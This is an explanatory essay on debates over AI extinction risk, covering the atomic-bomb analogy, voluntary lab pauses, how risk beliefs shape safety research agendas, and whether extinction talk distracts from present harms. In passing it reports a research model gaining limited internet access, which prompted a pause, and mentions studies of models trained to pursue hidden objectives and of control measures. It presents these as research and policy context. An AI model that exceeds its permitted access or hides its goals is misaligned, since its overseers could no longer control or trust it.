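In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat recalled learning in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project. He no longer had a reason to stay, so he left that December, five months before Germany surrendered. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had already disturbed him by remarking over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

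Almost everyone else on the Manhattan Project stayed after Joseph Rotblat left, even once Germany had surrendered. According to Rotblat, the most common reason was curiosity: scientists wanted to find out whether their calculations were right before debating how the bomb should be used. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed with him but feared for their careers. Richard Feynman later said that he had joined because of Germany and "simply didn't think" about whether to continue after its defeat.

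The history of the atomic bomb supports one of the critics' worries, that a project can outlast the reason for starting it because by then people have colleagues, momentum and an absorbing problem to solve. It also shows that people in a race can overestimate their rival, since the German programme the Allied scientists were racing had never come close to a bomb.

The comparison fails in other ways. Rotblat could leave with a clear conscience because Germany had dropped its bomb project, whereas AI companies see new products from their competitors every few weeks. The physicists also worked for a wartime government that could have ended the project with an order, but no single authority can stop private companies in several countries.

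The largest difference between the race to build AI and the race to build the atomic bomb is what winning would achieve. A country with an atomic bomb can deter an enemy that has one, and the bomb does not choose its own targets. If nobody can align a superintelligence, whoever builds it first is in as much danger as everyone else. Being first helps against a rival who would misuse AI that people can control, but it helps against AI that nobody can control only if the winner uses the lead to work out how to control it.

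The physicists could also calculate their risk better than AI developers can. Before the first test, some worried that the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire, and Hans Bethe and others worked out that it could not. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Hubinger's estimate of 10% is more than 30,000 times higher, and there are no known equations for checking it.

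### Can a laboratory slow down?

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its frontier training now runs without a live internet connection. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident prompted the decision.

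A frontier laboratory can therefore pause briefly and voluntarily, though the argument from competition can make this sound impossible. But OpenAI's pause lasted eleven days, and Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research. Neither company has tested the effects of stopping for as long as alignment might take to solve.

These pauses also do little to delay dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled Anthropic's delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. An effect this small is plausible when competitors keep training and much of Anthropic's own research continues.

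The estimate supports critics of building who say that one company's restraint is no substitute for an agreement. It also gives some support to the builders' premise that one careful company adds little to the speed of the race, because if removing six weeks of its training barely changes the date, so does adding six weeks. But the company's existence has also affected how fast its competitors move, and this reasoning doesn't account for that.

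A delay can still be useful if the company spends the time on safety, or if the delay persuades rivals that they could slow down without being overtaken. Many employees would welcome an agreement on slowing down. In a statement called Pacing the Frontier, which Revkin reproduces, 1,386 staff of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's view that progress may become so fast that "the world will need to pace" it.

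The laboratories would first need something to measure. Zarkesh sees a promising step in OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text and normally fall as pretraining improves. Laboratories guard these figures closely, and OpenAI released them with no assurance that others would do the same. OpenAI may also expect to benefit from an agreement based on them. But perplexity is only a rough guide to danger. Later training and safety filters change what a model will do, so two models with the same loss could pose very different risks.

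## How do these framings change what researchers work on?

Many people who stay in AI research and fear catastrophe choose what to work on by first multiplying the probability of catastrophe by the number of people it would kill. A 1% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.1% chance amounts to 8 million. Someone comparing this risk with a health programme certain to save 20 million lives would prioritise AI at 1% and the health programme at 0.1%, but has very little data for choosing between the two estimates.

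Some estimates differ by far more than a factor of ten. Lay people's median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in one question format, which implies 400 million expected deaths, and 1 in 15 million in another, which implies about 530.

### From expected deaths to priorities

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, made the ranking less sensitive to such estimates by counting future people. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10 million billion people could live on it. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. Bostrom assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts equally whenever it is lived. He concedes that nobody can assign precise probabilities to the main risks "through any rigorous statistical or scientific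 method", but argues that a risk can be hard to quantify without being negligible, just as a cave is unsafe for someone who can't tell whether it holds a hungry lion.

With numbers this large, almost any reduction in the risk outranks almost anything else, so whether a project reduces the risk at all matters far more than whether the risk is 1% or 0.1%. But nobody could detect a reduction of one in a hundred million, or distinguish it from an equally small increase. A safety technique that also makes models more useful, and so speeds up the race, could plausibly lower the risk or raise it.

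The philosopher David Thorstad objects that a high risk makes the future less valuable to protect. On his analysis, Harris explains in *Summary*, the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower. If every century carries the same 20% risk of extinction, people who get through this century can expect humanity to last about five centuries, counting this one. If the risk is 1%, they can expect about a hundred. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is therefore worth twenty times as much in the safer world. The objection is much weaker if the danger is high now but will soon fall, as it might if someone built a controllable superintelligence that protected people from other threats, but the prediction that it will fall needs its own evidence.

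People who share Hubinger's estimate can leave future generations out of the calculation. A 10% chance of everyone dying means 800 million expected deaths among people alive today.

Effective altruists compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness, because one more researcher may not be able to reduce even a large expected loss. Effective Altruism Concepts defines these as how much better the world would be if people solved the whole problem, how solvable it is, and how little attention it already gets. According to *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the test around 2013 at what later became Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt turned it into a formula in 2014. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* adds personal fit, since a gifted biologist may achieve little as a programmer.

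The formula multiplies three quantities: the good done by solving 1% of the problem, the share of the problem that 1% more resources would solve, and the percentage that one extra person adds to those resources. Suppose that, for the risk that amounts to 80 million expected deaths, 1% more resources would remove 0.01% of the risk, or 8,000 expected deaths. If 1,000 people already work on the problem, one more adds 0.1% to the resources and prevents 800 expected deaths. If 20,000 people already work on it, one more prevents 40. All these inputs are invented, and in practice the share of the problem that more resources would solve is about as hard to estimate as the probability of catastrophe.

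AI safety has become much less neglected. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences and found that safety's share rose from 0.5% (about 35 papers) in 2020 to 6.4% (about 1,290) in 2025. Someone who chose the field in 2020 because few people worked on it would need a different reason now, such as a belief that the danger has grown or that some topic within the field is still neglected.

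### From belief to agenda

A researcher who wants to build AGI will look for methods that make a model better at many things at once. Larger training runs have done this more dependably than specialised designs, so the goal favours scale. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) observes that current AGI efforts lean towards "sheer computational scale" and cluster in large technology companies. OpenAI chose scale early, setting up a profit-making arm with capped returns in 2019 and explaining that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing power and staff.

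The goal of AGI also favours automating AI research, because a system that could do the research would take over the remaining steps, as Good argued in 1965. In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI's internal targets were an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it was also trying to automate AI research.

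Once customers started paying for large language models, companies would probably have built larger ones even without any interest in AGI. But hardly anyone was making money from them in 2019, so OpenAI's decision that year is better evidence that the goal of AGI influenced research than any data centre built since.

Expecting an intelligence explosion leads researchers to different projects. If capabilities can jump from one model to the next, a company that waits for customers to report problems may learn of them too late, so it has a reason to test models before release and even during training. In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI published policies that commit them to test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to design a biological weapon, and to add safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. Google DeepMind published a similar policy in 2024.

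Silva finds that such policies have converged on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and argues that the policies determine which tests researchers build and that the tests influence which research gets funded and published. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists 34 papers on testing capabilities in general, 13 on AI's ability to carry out long tasks alone and 6 on weapons. Its editors chose what to include, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Someone who doubts an intelligence explosion will happen could still want many of these tests, because criminals can misuse an ordinary model.

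The work of OpenAI's Superalignment team is the clearest case of research designed for superintelligence. In July 2023 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike set out to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team studied how people might supervise a system more capable than themselves. Since no such system existed, it used a weak model to train a much stronger one and measured how far the stronger model could surpass the weak one. Few researchers would have chosen this experiment unless they expected superhuman AI. The team also had GPT-4 write explanations of what individual neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 do.

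OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Leike resigned, said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and went to Anthropic to continue similar research. His beliefs help explain what he worked on at both companies, but they did not guarantee him the resources to do it.

Researchers who expect powerful AI soon also have a reason to prefer quick projects. Suppose one project takes a year and another takes six years but would be four times as valuable, and neither has any value unless it is finished before powerful AI arrives. If there is a 20% chance that powerful AI arrives within six years, the long project has 3.2 times the expected value of the short one, ignoring the small chance that it arrives in the first year. If the chance is 80%, the long project has only 0.8 times the expected value. The short project becomes the better choice when the chance passes 75%.

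The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, was once the main centre for agent foundations, which tries to define ideas such as agency and optimisation mathematically so that engineers could design safe systems from first principles. MIRI moved from this work mainly to policy and public communication because it had become "increasingly pessimistic" about getting significant results "within the relevant timeframes".

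Silva's figures work out to about six agent foundations papers at these conferences in 2020 and about eight in 2025. The topic's share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because newcomers worked on other topics, so the drop doesn't show that the whole field made the same decision. The newcomers may have wanted faster results, or found work on language models easier to start and to publish.

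Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has changed too. Some researchers once hoped to reverse-engineer entire networks. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* describes a "pragmatic" alternative that uses simple tools to solve specific problems, such as detecting a hidden goal, and aims for "immediate, measurable impact". Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for this approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It suits people who expect powerful AI soon, but researchers might also have adopted it because progress on complete reverse-engineering was slow.

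### What the companies publish

Two studies counted what companies have published. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, from January 2022 to July 2024, on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse. They assigned each paper to one of eleven approaches, then predicted which approaches companies would pursue based on how each affects a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products.

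| Approach | Papers | Prediction in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback in training | 31 | Stays popular |
| Interpretability | 19 | Stays popular |
| Robustness to unusual inputs and attacks | 10 | Stays popular |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Stays popular |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Grows somewhat |
| Honest AI | 3 | Grows somewhat |
| Safety by design, including agent foundations | 2 | Stays thin |
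| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Grows somewhat |
| Model organisms (models deliberately made to misbehave) | 1 | Stays thin |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Stays thin |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 0 | Grows somewhat |

The four largest approaches account for 69 of the 80 papers. Companies that applied the neglectedness test within the field would instead favour empty topics, other things being equal. Usefulness explains this concentration better. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly as a safety technique, and it then turned out to make chatbots much more helpful. Either fear of misaligned AI or the wish to sell a good product could have produced those 31 papers.

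Some of the areas with little research have since grown. Google DeepMind's 2025 plan for AGI safety included monitoring and restricting models that might be misaligned. This is the idea behind control, and it fits the prediction. Model organisms received more attention than Delaney and colleagues expected from companies in general. They had warned that such research brings little commercial benefit, could alarm the public and might be used against a company in court as evidence that it knew of a danger. But in 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it, and three succeeded. OpenAI also studied models that it had deliberately made misaligned.

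Delaney and colleagues had thought that Anthropic, whose researchers pioneered the approach, might continue this research even against the company's incentives. If they were right about those incentives, this research is better evidence that beliefs affect the agenda than papers on human feedback are.

The count of zero papers on interacting systems is partly a result of the search method. DeepMind had a game theory team and had built a set of tests for cooperation between AI systems, but its papers did not meet the inclusion criteria, in some cases because their titles lacked the right keywords.

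Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used a broader sample in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. From 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025, they selected 1,178 on safety and reliability. The papers came from five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution received a share of the credit.

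They found that company research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models, work that mostly takes place before release. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with a group of high-risk topics in real-world use, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Company research also has a large influence on the field. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities.

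An apocalyptic framing could explain this concentration. If the first serious failure might leave no chance to recover, safety work has to come before release, whereas someone who expects an epochal change can plan to monitor products in use and repair the damage. But the universities, which have no products to protect, devoted only 6% of their papers to the same high-risk topics. The difference between 4% and 6% matters less than how little attention both groups gave these topics.

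The method may also make the neglect look worse than it is. Strauss and colleagues found the high-risk papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so they would have missed a paper on medical advice that mentioned patients but not hospitals or clinicians. Companies also revise their models in response to user feedback without having to publish a paper.

### AGI as the north star

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI as the goal of the whole field, whether people pursue it in hope or in fear. They describe six traps that make it harder to choose good research goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse.

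| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use one word for different goals | OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its ability to outperform people at most economically valuable work, but a reported agreement with Microsoft used $100 billion in profits |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts produce claims that experiments cannot refute | Researchers call a model's ability to link objects with their visual context "imagination" |
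| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers treat a choice of values as a technical matter | Proposals to measure "universal intelligence" don't discuss which abilities are worth having |
| Goal lottery | Luck or incentives select a goal that lacks merit | Teams chase top scores on tests that poorly reflect real use |
| Generality debt | Flexible tools let developers postpone deciding what they are for | Nobody can test a system under normal conditions if its makers say it works in any environment |
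| Normalized exclusion | Affected communities, other disciplines and researchers without large computers have little say | Developers claim that AI can replace experts without consulting those experts |

"Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research" recommends that researchers set specific goals, pursue many of them at once and let a wider range of people help choose them. It suggests benefiting human beings as the overarching goal if the field must have one. That goal is hard to oppose, but it is at least as vague as AGI and would give a researcher little help in choosing between two projects.

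Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider the reply that the field could keep AGI as its goal and define it better. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI, modelled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that such efforts might reduce some of the problems, but they answer that people want AGI as a goal mainly because it unifies the field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the word now carries too much hype for a careful definition to fix.

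Defenders of AGI as a goal can also point out that the companies that pursued it most openly built models that can translate, write software and answer medical questions, without anyone designing a separate system for each task. A field that divided its computing power evenly among hundreds of modest goals might never have paid for the training runs that showed this was possible. An ambitious goal can also make talented people and investors willing to put up with years of failure.

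The evidence for organising research around a single goal is mixed. DeepMind was founded to build AGI, and its AlphaFold system, which predicts the shapes of proteins, earned Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But the AlphaFold team had a precise target, help from biologists and a regular blind test against structures that other scientists had not yet published. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend similar conditions. The history of neural networks also supports having many goals, because most of the field neglected them for decades while a minority kept working on them. AGI itself was unfashionable when DeepMind started in 2010, so a field with one agreed goal would probably have chosen something else.

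Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are more convincing that these problems exist than about how much the goal of AGI adds to them. Researchers were chasing benchmark scores and making inflated claims long before AGI became a common aim, and the paper does not compare research that aims at AGI with similar research that doesn't. Researchers could test this by matching papers by topic, year and computing budget, then checking whether those that mention AGI define their terms less clearly or are harder to replicate.

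### What paper counts leave open

Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology for the concentration of research on models before release. They show that alignment research grew out of writing about existential risk, but that origin does not explain why companies still fund it. Their counts cannot separate the two causes, because both lead to the same papers. A company will study alignment whether it fears losing control of its model or wants the model to follow customers' instructions. A company also risks lawsuits if it publishes evidence of harm from its own product, which gives it a reason to publish research on unreleased models instead.

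Access to data could produce the same pattern without either motive. Companies hold the records of how people use their products, while academics mostly rely on public tests, incident reports and a few released collections of conversations. A professor who wanted to study how chatbots affect users over several months might study a model's test scores instead because no other data was available.

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, suggest five reasons why researchers divide their effort among risks as they do: companies have to obey regulations, they want products that people trust, some harms are easier to identify, some problems offer quicker progress, and academics follow industry. None of these reasons requires belief in an apocalypse, but Chalkidis and Søgaard say the list rests heavily on their own perception.

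Chalkidis and Søgaard also classed about 12% of papers at leading conferences in 2025 as AI safety, nearly twice Silva's share. They searched for keywords and included work on toxic language and factual errors, whereas Silva reserved the label mainly for work on highly capable systems and catastrophic risks. Measured trends in safety research can therefore depend on the definition of safety.

Secrecy distorts the counts further. Companies may hide work on resisting attacks because publishing it would help attackers, which makes their safety research look smaller than it is. But they also hide most of what makes their best models more capable, so safety looks like a larger share of their research. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, which may reflect a decision to tell competitors less.

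Counts of published research can easily mislead. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke classified 59 posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind, and found that safety's share of Anthropic's output had fallen steadily. One reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts on a separate alignment website, which the search had probably missed. Another argued that nobody can answer the question from public data, because laboratories publish so little of their work on frontier models.

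Better evidence would come from cases in which one possible cause changes and the others stay the same. The collapse of FTX in November 2022 removed a large funder of AI safety without affecting the arguments for it. If the researchers who lost grants kept their topics, belief probably mattered more than that funder's money. To test the effect of data access, companies could give usage records to a randomly chosen half of the academics who apply, then see whether that half publishes more on products in use. Surveying the same researchers about their timelines and projects for several years could show whether they start to expect AGI sooner and then choose shorter projects, or change projects first and adopt the timeline later.

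The most direct evidence is inside the companies. Managers know how many staff and how much computing power each project receives, including projects that never lead to a paper, and why they rejected other proposals. The framing changed the agenda if a manager rejected a six-year project because they expected AGI to arrive first, but not if they rejected it because the results might help someone sue the company.

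## Does concern about extinction draw attention away from present harms?

AI companies publish little about how their products affect people in everyday use, and some critics think fear of extinction contributes to this neglect. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a philosophical reply to the editorial, quotes this line. Today's risks include biased decisions, fraud, false information and loss of privacy. The editors' complaint has become known as the distraction argument.

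### The argument step by step

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews. In condensed form, it runs:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
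2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI causes today.
3. It therefore distracts from that harm.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt both.

Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this growth, because it made investors keener on AI and other people more afraid of it. However, fear of AGI had helped to start OpenAI, which made ChatGPT, so the two explanations aren't entirely separate.

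Technology executives are also prominent in AI policy. Swoboda and colleagues reply that tobacco and energy executives had similar influence and usually downplayed risks. They also find little sign that AI companies steer debate towards the future. When Google's Gemini model produced historically inaccurate images in early 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai called the results "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. But a company's response to one embarrassing failure is weak evidence of how it lobbies.

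In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Politicians could evidently deal with present harms while extinction was in the news. But these examples are a poor guide to current priorities, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and later that year California passed SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risks from frontier models.

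The second premise assumes that attention to one risk comes at the expense of another. Swoboda and colleagues answer that fear of extinction can strengthen the case for regulating AI now. They concede that some trade-offs are possible. For example, someone worried about bias might want companies to clean their training data, which might do nothing to prevent a takeover by AI. They conclude that the distraction claims are "largely unsupported", which is weaker than calling them false. Swoboda's co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023.

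Critics could make a simpler argument, that journalists and officials have limited time and the time they spend on extinction leaves less for present harms. Its weak point is the assumption that this time would otherwise go to present harms. An article about extinction might replace one about biased hiring software, or it might replace one about football. It might also lead an editor to commission more stories about AI of every kind.

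### The critics' best case

In the abstract for her 2025 NeurIPS keynote, *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci writes that pessimists and optimists both treat AGI or superintelligence as the pivotal moment, though generative AI already brings "profound challenges." Technology makes difficult things easy and scarce things abundant. Even without machines smarter than people, for example, a university that uses essays to identify hard-working applicants loses that signal once anyone can produce a good essay in seconds.

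Landymore reports in *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating* that when Tufekci raised present risks such as chatbot addiction, an audience member objected that researchers already knew about them. She answered, "I don't really see these discussions". Landymore also cites the journalist Alex Reisner, who observed that Yoshua Bengio worried about people using very powerful AI to influence public opinion but did not mention the fake videos that already do so. A speaker with limited time could easily distract from present harms without intending to, by choosing the largest danger and leaving out the rest. But Reisner also thought that many developers were working on tangible problems while public conversation focused on imagined ones. If so, present harms may get more attention in developers' work than in public discussion.

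Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, aims the argument at the companies. She leaves aside whether executives believe their warnings and calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She finds it suspicious that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk urged a slowdown in September 2026, just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. The timing is weak evidence, because Coxon's resignation only days earlier had put the subject in the news.

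Timnit Gebru, who helped coin the TESCREAL label, suggests a more specific mechanism. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she argues that executives market their systems as superintelligent "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems", and lobby to regulate themselves so that existing laws won't make them liable. A court can already treat a harmful chatbot as a defective product. If lawmakers see it instead as an unprecedented intelligence that needs new rules, its maker may delay liability for years. To establish that this happens, Gebru would need cases in which talk of superintelligence delayed or weakened a claim under existing law.

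In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) rejects the idea that companies raise extinction as a diversion, arguing that experts with no stake in those companies are just as worried. He cites the 2024 AI Impacts survey, in which over half of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. This is a good answer to the charge of a plot, but it doesn't answer Lennard, because even a sincere warning can crowd out other news.

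### What warnings do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

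Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The rise on a ten-point scale in June was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

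| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

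Only the rise in February was statistically significant at the usual threshold of P < 0.05. Distraction would appear as a fall, and the only one was a drop of 0.42 in perceived impact in May, which narrowly missed that threshold. Hoes and Gilardi ran a larger experiment in June, partly to replicate the earlier ones, and did not find the drop again. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that any true fall in June was probably no larger than 0.2 points out of ten. Whichever headlines they had read, participants also considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

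Five headlines are little exposure compared with years of news coverage. Ratings also don't force participants to choose between the two kinds of risk, since they can give both nine out of ten. Hoes and Gilardi also collected some rankings, but they based their test of distraction on the ratings. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, went further, concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

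The experiments can't support that conclusion because worry, unlike a budget, has no fixed total. A reader can become more afraid of extinction without becoming less afraid of fraud. But a regulator with ten investigators who assigns four to catastrophic risks has six left for everything else, however worried the public is about fraud. The officials, foundation staff and managers who make such decisions are also a tiny group, and a sample of the public provides little evidence about them.

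Public opinion may give campaigners who fear catastrophe a practical reason to talk more about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships or mental health, raised concern about AI more than messages about extinction did. Most of the team came from advocacy and campaigning organisations, which want to know what mobilises people.

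### Two fields that seldom write together

Researchers who study the dangers of AI fall roughly into two fields. AI ethics deals mainly with fairness, accountability and harm to people now. AI safety has concentrated on keeping systems reliable and under control, and concern about existential risk was one of its original motives.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often researchers in the two fields work together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 were on safety, 2,959 were on ethics, and 609 (9.5%) used terms from both.

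Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field, either safety or ethics. If researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to field, the figure would have been about half. Roytburg and Miller also found that five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the field labels at random.

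Some of their other evidence for a deep split is weaker. They stress that 58% of the shortest routes between the fields pass through the best-connected 1% of authors, and that losing a few people could therefore cut the link. But the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this dependence comes from the shape of the network and has little to do with safety and ethics. In addition, 51% of authors with two or more papers had used terms from both fields. The study also doesn't compare the two fields with other neighbouring specialities, such as computer vision and language processing, whose members probably write mostly with each other too.

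Few papers in either field discuss the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model score 3,536 papers and classed 95.4% as "disengagement". They describe this as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper on recognising blurry road signs would get the same label because it had no reason to mention the other field. 59 papers tried to connect the two fields and only 32, under 1%, set out to discredit the other side, so the hostility visible on social media is rare in the research.

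How often two groups of researchers publish together does not show whether they compete for resources, since groups that never collaborate may also have separate funders. Roytburg and Miller describe the distraction argument as one of the tensions behind the divide but do not test it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define the divide as a struggle over resources such as attention and funding, but say that studying the institutions involved would require fieldwork, which their methods do not include.

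### Problems the fields share

Safety funding can also help with present harms directly, because many of the technical problems are the same. An earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), examined 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and sorted the risks they addressed into eight types. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, meaning corrupted or unusual data that makes a system fail. Many others dealt with ways to monitor a system's behaviour or protect it from attack. A hospital using an ordinary diagnostic program needs these protections, as would anyone trying to control a superintelligence.

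Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that equating safety with existential risk may drive away researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt that risk against useful safety measures. These effects would harm safety work itself, so even people who fear extinction have a reason not to talk only about that.

The review probably exaggerates how much of the field concerns present systems. Its search terms included words such as "robust", which are common in ordinary machine-learning papers, and it left out forums such as LessWrong, where much of the writing on existential risk appears. The search also ended in November 2023. Shared methods also help with some present harms much more than others. For example, a technique that makes a model reliable does nothing for someone whose employer uses a reliable model to monitor them.

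Concern about extinction can also draw attention to present harms. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing AI could make other existential risks worse. If AI-generated falsehoods destroyed trust in health officials, for example, a later pandemic could kill far more people. Someone who cared only about extinction would then have a reason to fund work against false information today. The paper proposes such mechanisms but leaves their likelihood to later research, so it can't show how much of that work would be worth funding for this reason.

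### What the experts report

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 of them to learn why so little of this research involves human participants. Some of the answers also bear on whether concern about extinction distracts from present harms. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines least. Interviewees said that the safety and ethics communities had largely aligned goals and that the main obstacle to collaboration was finding the right people and expertise. But one governance researcher felt that safety dominated a conference meant to unite the fields because "the safety groups have money and presence".

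That remark supports the critics, but it comes from one person and doesn't show where the money would otherwise have gone. The survey provides a partial check. Researchers rated lack of funding as a barrier to studies with people, on a scale from 0 to 4. Technical researchers rated it 2.1, and those studying social aspects of AI rated it 2.2. If safety funding had left the second group with much less money, the gap would probably be larger. But many technical researchers don't work on existential risk, and the question covered only one kind of study.

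The interviews also suggest that the drive to build more capable AI draws attention away from present harms. One doctoral student, whose adviser "just wants to improve on the benchmarks and achieve AGI", planned to slip work on social questions into what looked like ordinary AI research. The industry spends far more on building more capable systems than on safety and ethics combined, so both fields could gain if some of that money were redirected.

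### Money, staff and officials' time

The available funding figures show no sign of a collapse in support for work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a five-year grant of $570,000. In August 2023, three months after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, it gave the group a three-year grant of $1.33 million, nearly four times as much per year. But interest in all kinds of AI was rising fast by then, and the grant might have been even larger without the talk of extinction.

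Suppose a foundation raises its AI budget from $10 million to $30 million while the share for present harms falls from 80% to 40%. Work on present harms now gets $12 million instead of $8 million. If fear of extinction brought in all the new money, this work has gained $4 million. If the budget would have tripled anyway and kept its old split, this work would have received $24 million, so it has lost $12 million. It's impossible to tell which case is true from totals and shares alone.

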